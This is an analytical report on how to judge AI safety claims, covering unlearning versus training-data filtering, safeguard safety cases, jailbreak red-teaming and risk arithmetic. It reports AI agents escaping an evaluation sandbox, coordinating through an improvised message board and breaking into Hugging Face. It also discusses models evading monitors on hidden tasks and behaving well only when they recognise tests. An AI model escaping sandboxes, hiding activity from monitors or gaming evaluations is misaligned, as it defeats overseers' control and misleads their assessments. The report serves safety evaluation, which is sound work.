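The three kinds of claim hold up differently depending on who is able to retrain the model.

| Form of release | Inability claim | Propensity claim, including refusal | Safeguard claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat: users can only send messages | Survives, if the tests drew out the model's full ability | Survives as a rate, for the kinds of use and attack that the testers covered | Survives while the company keeps the weights secure |
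| Hosted fine-tuning: customers can retrain a copy that stays with the company | Survives, if the tests included retraining of the kind on offer | Holds for the original model; each customer's version needs its own tests | Survives, if the checks on training data, finished models and use work |
| Open weights: anyone can retrain and run a copy | Survives, if the model still fails after the developer's best attempt at harmful retraining, with a margin for later methods | Holds only for people who run the published version unchanged | Fails, except for people who choose to keep the safeguards |

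A hosted model moves to the last row if somebody steals its weights. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add filters, but they protect only against misuse of its own service. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems around the models and decide how to keep those systems safe.

The inability claim in the last row also has to hold for longer than the others. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a comparison at release can't determine how much harm a model will enable later, and recommends new tests after any material change, such as better tools for agents. A company that hosts its model can withdraw it after a bad result, but OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss because other people already have the weights.

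## Claims that dangerous knowledge was removed

OpenAI could publish gpt-oss because, by its own tests, the model stayed below the High threshold even after harmful retraining. A developer whose model would cross that threshold might try to remove the dangerous knowledge. Someone who has the weights may need only ten training examples to undo a model's refusals, but restoring knowledge that is really gone means teaching the model the subject, which takes suitable material, computing time and some skill. A claim that knowledge was removed is therefore much stronger than a claim that the model refuses, though it doesn't mean that nobody can put the knowledge back.

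Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model in two ways. Unlearning tries to remove it from a finished model, so it is cheap and can be done late. *Data filtering* leaves dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Developers must choose what to filter before the most expensive stage of training, and can change that choice only by training a new model.

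### Unlearning and what it left behind

Much of the research on unlearning uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of some 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, hacking and chemistry, introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Publishing questions about how to build weapons would help attackers, so the test covers knowledge that comes before the dangerous kind, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. A high score doesn't mean a model is dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

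Li and colleagues also offered an unlearning method. It trains the model on one set of texts to forget and another to retain, distorting its internal computations on the first and keeping them close to the original on the second. The model's scores on the dangerous questions fell sharply, but it kept most of its general ability. Li and colleagues wrote that even after a jailbreak, such models "lack the hazardous knowledge necessary to enable malicious users". As evidence, they reported that neither probes of the model's internals nor adversarial prompts could recover the knowledge. They were considering models served through an API, whose users have no access to the weights.

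*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested whether unlearning had removed the knowledge or only made it harder to reach. It compared two unlearning methods with ordinary refusal training on the same topics, using a small open-weight model, Zephyr-7B. The unlearning methods were RMU, which came from the WMDP team, and NPO, a more general technique. Before any treatment, the model answered 64.4 percent of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

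| What the researchers did to the treated model | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Read its answer from an intermediate layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Retrained it on ten examples from the texts to retain | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Cancelled the change in its internal computations, leaving the weights alone | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

The ten examples came from material designed not to overlap with the knowledge under test, so they can't have taught the model the answers. The answers must still have been in the weights. The result in the last row is even harder to explain as learning, because the researchers changed no weights. They found the direction in which the treatment had shifted the model's computations at each layer and subtracted it while the model ran. RMU, the method that scored best when tested with a probe, was also the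 easiest to reverse. With a thousand examples from the texts the models were meant to retain, all three models recovered completely.

Łucki and colleagues had more access than RMU's designers meant it to withstand, and the designers had already reported that fine-tuning could undo it. RMU may therefore still be useful behind an API. But the result does show that "lack the hazardous knowledge" was the wrong description, since the method produced something closer to refusal.

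More recent work has not overturned this. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Deeb and Roger recovered more than 88 percent of the supposedly removed knowledge. It also reports that quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory, can accidentally restore such knowledge. One explanation, described in the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), is that after NPO the model's poor performance on the forgotten topic depends on very exact parameter values, so a small change to the weights reverses it. Researchers now try to prevent this by simulating the most damaging small change during unlearning and training the model to perform poorly on the topic despite it. That may make attacks harder, but the same kind of defence failed in TamperBench when attackers could choose their method.

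### Deep Ignorance

Filtering has a better record. In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, identical except for their training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, an open research group, and AISI.

Their filter has two stages. Software first checks each document against a list of terms typical of writing about biological threats. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to the accompanying blog post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*. More than 90 percent of documents contain fewer than two of them and pass without further checks. The rest go through a small classifier, trained on documents labelled by experts and by a language model, which selects the ones to discard. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much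 computation as training. The team also built a stricter version without the classifier, which discarded every document the list had caught, about 8 percent of the main training data.

Someone who always picks the longest answer scores 46 percent on the WMDP biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models scored at about chance on it. The 46 percent figure also matters for interpreting the unlearning results. RMU's recovery to 61.6 percent is well beyond what test-taking tricks could achieve, but NPO's 52.7 percent is less conclusive.

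The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. The team then attacked them by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with defences added after training, which in earlier studies had failed within several hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly disabled *circuit breaking*, one of the strongest added defences, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics.

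O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps much of a barrier, because someone who can run a hundred steps can run a few thousand more for very little money. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) use the same experiment to estimate that undoing the filtering costs less than $100. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable training text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that text could be the real obstacle, because collecting good material on an actual weapon would take money and expertise, though nobody has measured how much.

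An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use text in the prompt, so it complements filtering, but no defence survived an attack that combined retraining with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with a search tool could read the papers without the model's help. That is a fair response for a weak model that looks up facts, but it is less reassuring for a strong one that can compare fifty papers and work out which method would succeed.

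O'Brien and colleagues tested models that were weak by the standards of 2025, and the tests covered factual knowledge rather than laboratory skill. They also suspect that filtering works only for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to toxic language to avoid it. If so, filtering can support a claim that a model doesn't know something, but not a claim about how it will behave.

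### Later tests of filtering

In the same month, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which compared pairs of models, one trained on filtered data and the other on the same amount of unfiltered data. It reports that filtering reduced performance on WMDP questions by 33 percent. Accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the 33 percent refers to the 2.9 points lost out of the 8.7 by which the unfiltered model beat chance. General ability did not drop significantly. However, the unfiltered model knew little to begin with, and the researchers left the question of retraining to future work.

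They also found that a filter can do well in testing and badly in use. A prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of their classifiers at sorting sample documents. When they added it as a second check on the real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than one trained with no filtering. They suspect that the sample documents, which language models had written, didn't resemble the real ones.

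Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) handled medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents removed instead, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the computation. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, which is encouraging for larger systems.

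Their retraining results are more mixed. They measured how much medical text it took to retrain each model to match the unfiltered one. The model with tokens removed needed 13 times as much as a model treated with RMU, but the model with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues, who also removed whole documents, had found an advantage of more than ten times over defences added later. The two experiments differed in subject, model size and the defences they compared against, so knowing that a model was filtered is little help in predicting how much retraining would restore the knowledge.

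In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues extended the question to protein models, which biologists use to design and study molecules and which developers usually publish with open weights. They left viral proteins out of the training data for models of up to 3 billion parameters. The larger models lost more of their ability on viral proteins and kept almost all of it on others. Training the largest filtered model on the missing sequences restored its ability to predict viral sequences for between $47 and $79 of computing time. Larger models cost more to restore, and restoring them took a larger share of the original training. Rathi and Radford had found that this share shrinks as language models grow, so nobody can yet extrapolate with confidence to a frontier model. Viral sequences are also easy to find in public databases, which removes the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues relied on.

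### Claude Opus 5 and the missing hacking lessons

A company can also leave a skill out of the later stages of training, when a model practises tasks. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 states that the company "did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks", and that any such skill probably comes from general improvement. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had deliberately withheld the training, a slightly stronger claim. A company that sets no hacking exercises can still train its model on large amounts of code.

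The card shows how much ability arose anyway. Anthropic ran these tests with its production safeguards off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks on Chrome's V8 engine (ExploitBench) | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Working attacks on Firefox, in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Open-source targets where it found at least a crash (OSS-Fuzz) | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios solved (CyScenarioBench) | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

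Quartz reports that Anthropic had taken the same approach with Opus 4.8, so a change in cyber training probably doesn't explain the jump from 2 complete attacks to 99. Anthropic also made nearly the same statement about Claude Sonnet 5, which produced no complete attacks on that test, so readers can't tell from the statement whether a model can write such attacks. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5. It judged that the model could attack small companies' poorly secured networks once inside.

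Leaving hacking exercises out of training may have had some effect. Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but noticeably worse at exploiting them. On OSS-Fuzz, it took full control of 4 targets, while Mythos 5 took full control of 13. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes part of the gap to the missing training but suspects that the model's smaller size matters too, and he expects the approach to stop working before long. Anthropic did not publish a comparison with a version of Opus 5 that had practised hacking, so outsiders can't separate the two causes. ITPro reports that Anthropic went further with the earlier Opus 4.7 and tried to lower its cyber performance during training.

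Hacking ability is hard to remove by omission, because so much of it is ordinary programming skill applied to somebody else's software. Anthropic gave Opus 5 much the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5 rather than relying on the omission, so the case that the public service is safe depends mainly on a safeguard claim.

### Telling removal from suppression

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gives a reasonable standard for unlearning. The model should remain unable to show the unwanted behaviour even when someone tries to extract the knowledge, in unfamiliar situations such as a foreign language, and after a small amount of fine-tuning.

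Relearning speed is the most informative of these tests. Any model can learn a subject from enough text, so recovery alone doesn't show that the knowledge had remained. Testers also need to consider how quickly the model recovered it and what it was trained on. If training on unrelated material restores the knowledge, the model still had it. Deeb and Roger used a related design, retraining a model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others. When testers retrain on the forgotten subject, they need to know how long a model that never learned it would take. By Rathi and Radford's measure, the RMU model relearned medicine with a thirteenth of the text that the token-filtered model needed, which suggests that much of its medical knowledge had survived.

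If a probe can read the right answers from a model's internal computations, the model has the knowledge, even if its own answers don't reveal it. If the probe fails, the knowledge may still be there in a form that it misses. A probe found almost no knowledge in the RMU model, for example, but the model recovered it after ten examples. Testers also have to probe for the right thing. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still tell medical words from other words nearly as well as the unfiltered model could, although they answered medical exam questions at about chance level.

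The ideal comparison is with a model trained the same way but without the dangerous material. Łucki and colleagues describe the gold standard for unlearning as a model that nobody could distinguish from one retrained without the data. Training a second model costs about as much as training the first, so researchers make this comparison with small models, and a company is unlikely to make it with its largest. Without the comparison, even an honest claim can be hard to evaluate. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers later trained it on such genomes and improved some of its risky abilities. But, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done. So nobody can say how much the filtering had reduced those abilities or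 how much of that reduction the retraining reversed.

These tests allow a fairer reading of statements that a model lacks some knowledge.

| Statement | Evidence behind it | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: unlearned models "lack the hazardous knowledge" | Low test scores; probes and adversarial prompts that failed | Suppression, since others restored the scores of an RMU model with ten unrelated examples |
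| O'Brien and colleagues: filtered models "lack internalized dangerous knowledge" | An unfiltered twin, near-chance scores and 10,000 steps of hostile retraining | Removal of facts from a small model, until somebody supplies them in the prompt or pays for more training |
| The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model: its training data exclude many viral proteins | A large drop in predicting the effects of viral mutations, and little loss elsewhere | Missing ability in the model as released; retraining restored similar models for less than $100 |

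Large developers' statements about filtering are usually too vague for such a table. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues looked at several statements on filtering harmful content, including ones from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. None gave precise details of what the company had filtered, how, how much, or how it had checked the result. Anthropic's description of Opus 5's training data is no more specific. It mentions "data cleaning and filtering methods" but doesn't name any subject they removed.

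## Evidence that safeguards prevent harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer needs explicit measures against misuse. Opus 5 has such an ability in hacking. Evidence that such measures work comes mostly from people who try to defeat them.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents the argument for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant, without safeguards, would give a beginner real help in causing large-scale harm. The developer therefore cannot make an inability claim. The argument builds on the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* and has five steps.

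1. State whom the safeguards must stop, and from doing what.
2. List the layers of protection.
3. Measure how much effort a determined tester needs to get past them.
4. Convert that effort into expected harm.
5. Keep measuring after release, and commit to act when the figure changes.

AISI asks developers to explain why their evidence is sufficient and encourages them to let outsiders review the explanation. It does not prescribe the calculation in step 4.

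### Whom the safeguards must stop

In the worked example, the safeguards have to stop a "novice", someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. Evidence for this narrow claim doesn't show that the safeguards would stop a state with a weapons programme. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

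AISI sorts the layers into three groups. *System safeguards* keep people who can use the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it. In the worked example, these are refusal training and classifiers that check every request and answer. *Access safeguards* keep people out of the system through identity checks and bans. *Maintenance safeguards* keep the other two groups effective over time. The hypothetical developer pays for reports of jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice, and updates the assistant and classifiers every 24 hours.

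Because refusal training is one of the layers, a test of all of them together partly measures propensity.

Neither document deals properly with theft of the weights. AISI leaves it out of scope, and the worked example relies only on the judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the external layers, as can someone who downloads an open-weight model. The whole claim therefore depends on the company's computer security, and a complete case would also need evidence about that security.

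### Measuring effort

Experts on the type of harm write a set of requests that a real attacker would need answered. A red team then tries to get the protected assistant to answer them. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as a version of the model that answers everything). For each tester, this produces a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.

The testers should be more skilled than the novices they imitate, have at least the same resources, and earn large sums for getting past the safeguards. They should not own shares in the company, because that might make them less keen to find a problem. Testers who keep losing their accounts to bans have less time to look for weaknesses, so the developer leaves their accounts open and tells them when they would have been banned. A separate team works out how long it would take to get a new account, and the developer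 adds that to the time the testers spent.

Measuring how long it takes to bypass a safeguard is better than measuring its block rate, which describes only the examples that testers chose. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the ceiling of Anthropic's own test of how many harmful hacking examples they catch, but Anthropic still does not expect them to be perfectly robust.

Anthropic also hired outside firms to attack the safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests, trying to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. Its testers got no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, and found no *universal jailbreak*, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks. In four sessions, they produced a working attack to which Fable 5.1 had contributed. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use. Gray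 Swan's automated attacker failed on all 100 of its harmful questions, but got useful information on two of 100 dual-use ones. Zero successes in 100 tries is still compatible with a true success rate of about 3 percent.

These results are encouraging, but 74 hours is about nine working days, which is less than the worked example's minimum for one serious attempt. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues want the red team to keep searching for months after release, using whatever jailbreaks circulate online.

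### From effort to expected harm

If getting past the safeguards takes longer than the assistant would save, it is of no use to the attacker. Most results are less clear-cut, so Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues propose a formula for the expected harm per year:

*R* = *a* · *D* · ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a success, *f*(*t*) describes how long people persist, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after working for time *t*. The developer calculates *R* with no assistant, with an unprotected assistant, and with a protected one. The key quantity is how much the protected assistant raises the risk above the level with no assistant.

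The red team's measurements enter through *p*. Suppose an attacker makes *Q* requests a day and needs *r* of them answered. Without safeguards this takes *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards it also takes *E*(*r*), the time spent getting past them, so the attacker reaches the same chance of success later:

*p*(protected, *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(unprotected, *r*/*Q*)

Suppose ten people a year each work for an average of 125 days, and each day of work with an assistant that has no safeguards gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. That works out to 0.125 successes a year, or one every eight years. With no assistant, the daily chance is 1 in 40,000, which gives one success every 32 years. If safeguards double the time the work takes, there is one success every 16 years, which is still twice the risk with no assistant. The safeguards would have to quadruple the time to remove the added risk.

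Nobody knows the values of *a*, *D* and *f*, so the developer has to ask experts to estimate them. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call their formula a toy model and say that some of its assumptions are false, though developers can choose cautious values to compensate. For example, the formula treats the number of attempts as fixed, but a helpful assistant might lead more people to try. The method suits slow harms best, because even safeguards that take days to defeat give little protection if an attacker needs only a few answers.

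### Responding when a safeguard fails

The hypothetical developer promises to correct any dangerous deployment within a month, by improving the safeguards or restricting access. To check that a month is short enough, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak appears and the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. With their example values, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to use the assistant's help. So the safety case can hold even if every safeguard fails at once, provided the harm is slow and the developer notices the failure.

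According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and the US government imposed export controls on them three days later, after Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases.

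The episode shows that a company can withdraw a hosted model almost immediately and can build and test a repair in under three weeks, but not that a company would withdraw one without a government order. Anthropic disputed how serious the report was, because several weaker models could find the same flaws.

To settle such disputes, Anthropic and its partners have drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of jailbreaks. As Anthropic describes it, the score depends on how much ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The gain in ability is relative to the tools available at the time, so a jailbreak can become less severe as other tools improve. When Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, it means the top level of this scale, so less severe jailbreaks may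 still exist.

### Do the layers fail together?

Developers use several layers of safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail on the same attempts.

Suppose three filters each miss 5 percent of harmful attempts. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000. If the same attempts defeat all three, 1 in 20 gets through, the same as with one filter.

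When filters share only some of their failures, the result is closer to the worst case than one might expect. The table assumes that some attempts defeat every filter for a common reason, that failures on the remaining attempts are independent, and that each filter still misses 5 percent of attempts overall.

| Attempts that defeat every filter for a common reason | Attempts that get past all three | Chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through |
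|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8,000 | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 900 | 11% |
| 1% | about 1 in 100 | 64% |
| 5% | 1 in 20 | over 99% |

If a fifth of each filter's misses are shared, about 80 times as many attempts get through as the independent calculation predicts. The last column is calculated as if every attempt were a random draw, but real attackers look for the shared weakness and reuse it once they find it.

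There is little public evidence on the size of this overlap. The outside tests of Fable 5.1 attacked its safeguards together, so the results include any overlap but don't show how large it is. Testing the safeguards together is the right way to check a developer's overall claim, since it doesn't require assuming that the layers are independent. However, it can't identify which layer the developer should improve.

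The published designs show that some layers cannot be independent. In the worked example, bans and reports to the police depend on incidents that the classifiers have logged, so an attempt that the classifiers miss is unlikely to trigger either. In Anthropic's protection against hacking with Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic and a separate classifier examines only what the probe flags, so the classifier can't catch anything the probe misses. If the system blocked a request only when both flagged it, and each independently missed 5 percent of harmful requests, the pair would miss 9.75 percent. This design reduces false alarms and lets Anthropic set the probe to flag very broadly.

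Filters that the same company trained on similar examples probably share blind spots. A developer could measure this by collecting the attempts that got past the first filter and running the second on them. If the second filter misses about 5 percent of these, the same share it misses of attempts in general, the failures look independent. If it misses most of them, it adds little protection.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

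The clearest example of safety claims that apply to a service comes from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two configurations of one model that Anthropic released on 1 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 has the looser safeguards, and only vetted organisations, at first all in the United States, can use it directly.

With safeguards off, Fable 5.1 wrote working attacks on Firefox in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 22 for the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic still concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8. On most interfaces, the service passes a request to Opus 4.8 whenever Fable 5.1's classifiers flag it. The classifiers fired consistently throughout Anthropic's hacking tests, so Fable 5.1 did about as well as Opus 4.8. Anthropic's conclusion is therefore a safeguard claim, and it does not hold for any request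 that the classifiers miss.

Vetting users provides much of the protection for Mythos 5.1 that classifiers provide for Fable 5.1. The evidence should therefore concern whether Anthropic can recognise legitimate security researchers and biologists, and whether those users prevent others from using their accounts. Tests of Fable 5.1's classifiers don't provide evidence on either point.

The model and the service also performed differently on ordinary harmful requests. Through the API with no system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67 percent of them, the lowest rate of the five recent Claude models that Anthropic compared. On claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, it reached 99.53 percent, almost level with the best. Anthropic ran both tests without its production classifiers, so neither figure describes the fully protected service.

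### The cost of blocking legitimate requests

The same system prompt raised refusals of harmless requests from 0 to 0.34 percent. That increase is small, but classifiers can be much more intrusive. Because real attackers are rare, most of the sessions a classifier stops can be harmless. Suppose 1 session in 100,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 99 percent of those sessions but wrongly stops 1 percent of the rest. In a million sessions, it would stop about 10 malicious ones and 10,000 harmless ones.

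When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it accepted that its safeguards would block many harmless requests. It blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model, because it thought that misuse could be catastrophic and that refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. For hacking, it set a wide "safety margin", so only requests that looked very clearly safe got through. The classifier it added after the June report flagged even more harmless requests during routine coding.

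Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. This is one customer's account, but excessive blocking could make people less safe as well as less productive if enough of them move to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

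Anthropic has since loosened both sets of safeguards. In August it reduced biology-related interventions by about 85 percent in its own testing, mostly by allowing everyday medical and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. In September it reported around 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for Fable 5.1 in its programming tool, Claude Code. Part of that drop comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, so the drop doesn't prove that the classifier has become more accurate. Neither percentage measures how many legitimate requests the service still blocks.

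The safeguards also make the product worse at some tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Anthropic reports scores of 60.9 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8 percent for Fable 5.1, whose safeguards handed some tasks to older models.

Earlier tests of a safeguard become weaker evidence each time a company loosens it. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reran an earlier test in which an automated attacker may call the protected model up to 400 times while pursuing a concrete goal, such as a ransomware attack. It found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

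### The Hugging Face incident

Developers also use safeguards against their own models, especially when testing for dangerous abilities. OpenAI runs such tests in sandboxes, which limit the programs a model can run and what it can access outside the test. Some tasks have no internet access, and in most settings OpenAI intends its agents to have no contact with one another.

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also reached other outside systems, including those of a Modal Labs customer.

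A claim that safeguards stop most attacks can still be true after a failure, but a single escape disproves a claim that agents are isolated. OpenAI also had evidence against isolation before the breach. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. The monitoring worked but prevented nothing, because nobody acted on it. A safeguard claim that relies on monitoring therefore needs evidence about what people do after an alert. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues suggest that developers practise their responses before release.

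According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. If earlier models never tried to leave a sandbox, the absence of escapes reflects their behaviour and is hardly any evidence that the sandbox is secure. A developer can learn how secure it is only by having capable attackers, human or AI, try to get out. OpenAI's planned changes include regular automated security testing, tighter network controls, monitoring of the models' written reasoning and a central process for handling incidents.

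Monitoring needs similar tests, and Anthropic has published some results on how often a model can complete a hidden task without a monitoring model noticing. On one test, LinuxArena, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22 percent of the time with extended reasoning off and 13.9 percent with it on. The monitor was Opus 4.8, which had recently replaced the weaker Opus 4.6. Against the old monitor, the earlier Mythos Preview had succeeded 15 percent of the time in both settings, so the stronger monitor has done little more than offset the stronger model's gains.

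## How one safety argument combines the three kinds

A monitor's failure to catch some hidden misbehaviour matters only if the model misbehaves, and misbehaviour leads to a catastrophe only if the model is able to cause one. So a developer who wants to state one overall risk has to combine evidence about ability, behaviour and safeguards. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR grouped its findings under "means", "motive" and "opportunity". These roughly correspond to ability, behaviour and safeguards.

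The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

*P*(harm) = *P*(can) × *P*(would | can) × *P*(nothing stops it | can and would)

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its model could cause some catastrophe, a 1 percent chance that a model with this ability would try within a year, and a 10 percent chance that nothing would stop the attempt. The risk for that year is 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. Such an argument is appealing because the result is small even though no single factor is tiny.

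If somebody steals the weights, the last factor becomes 1 and the risk rises to 0.005. If the thief also retrains the model to attempt the harm, the middle factor becomes 1 as well, and the risk is 0.5, which is the chance that the model has the ability.

### When one failure affects two factors

The multiplication is correct only if each factor takes the earlier ones into account. The 10 percent has to be the chance of failing to stop a model that both can do the harm and is trying to. Such a model might differ from the models the developer used to test its monitoring.

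Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the model can recognise the tests. If it can, it behaves well when it believes people are checking, so its chance of trying is 20 percent instead of 1 percent. The same skill helps it avoid monitoring, so an attempt gets past it half the time instead of a tenth of the time.

| | The tests are accurate (90% chance) | The model sees through the tests (10% chance) |
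|---|---|---|
| Can | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Would, if it can | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Nothing stops it | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Risk in this case | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Contribution to the total | 0.00045 | 0.005 |

The total is about 0.0055, eleven times the original figure, and more than 90 percent of it comes from the less likely case. Averaging each factor over both cases still gives too low an estimate. The average chance of trying is 2.9 percent, and the average chance that nothing stops the attempt is 14 percent. Multiplying these by 0.5 gives about 0.002, less than half the true total, because both chances are high in the same case.

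These numbers are invented, but they help show which evidence is worth collecting. Halving the model's rate of trying in the case where the tests are accurate reduces the total by about 4 percent, while halving the chance that the model recognizes the tests as tests reduces it by almost half.

### The argument for Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* made an argument of this sort for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Sabotage here means that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It made four claims:

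- **Prior expectations.** A model that Anthropic trains in its usual way is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of its own.
- **Alignment assessment.** Anthropic's tests, monitoring and study of the model's internals found no evidence of such goals.
- **Inability to undermine the assessment.** The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
- **Limited opaque reasoning and planning.** The model is too limited in reasoning without writing its thoughts down, and in carrying out long plans, to do ambitious harm easily while monitoring is in place.

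The claims about prior expectations and the alignment assessment concern propensity. The other two claims are inability claims, but neither is about whether the model could cause a catastrophe. The model's inability to hide supports the evidence about its behaviour, and its limits in reasoning and planning support the safeguards.

A little probability shows why the inability to hide matters so much. Let *p* be the chance, before any tests, that the model has dangerous goals, and let *m* be the chance that a model with such goals would pass the assessment anyway. If a model without them always passes, the chance that a model has dangerous goals after passing is:

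*P*(dangerous goals | passed) = *mp* / (*mp* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose *p*, the chance before the assessment that the model has dangerous goals, is 5 percent. If a model with such goals would pass 5 percent of the time, a pass reduces that chance to about 0.26 percent. If it would pass half the time, a pass reduces the chance to about 2.6 percent. If it would always pass, the chance remains 5 percent, and a pass is no evidence about the model's goals.

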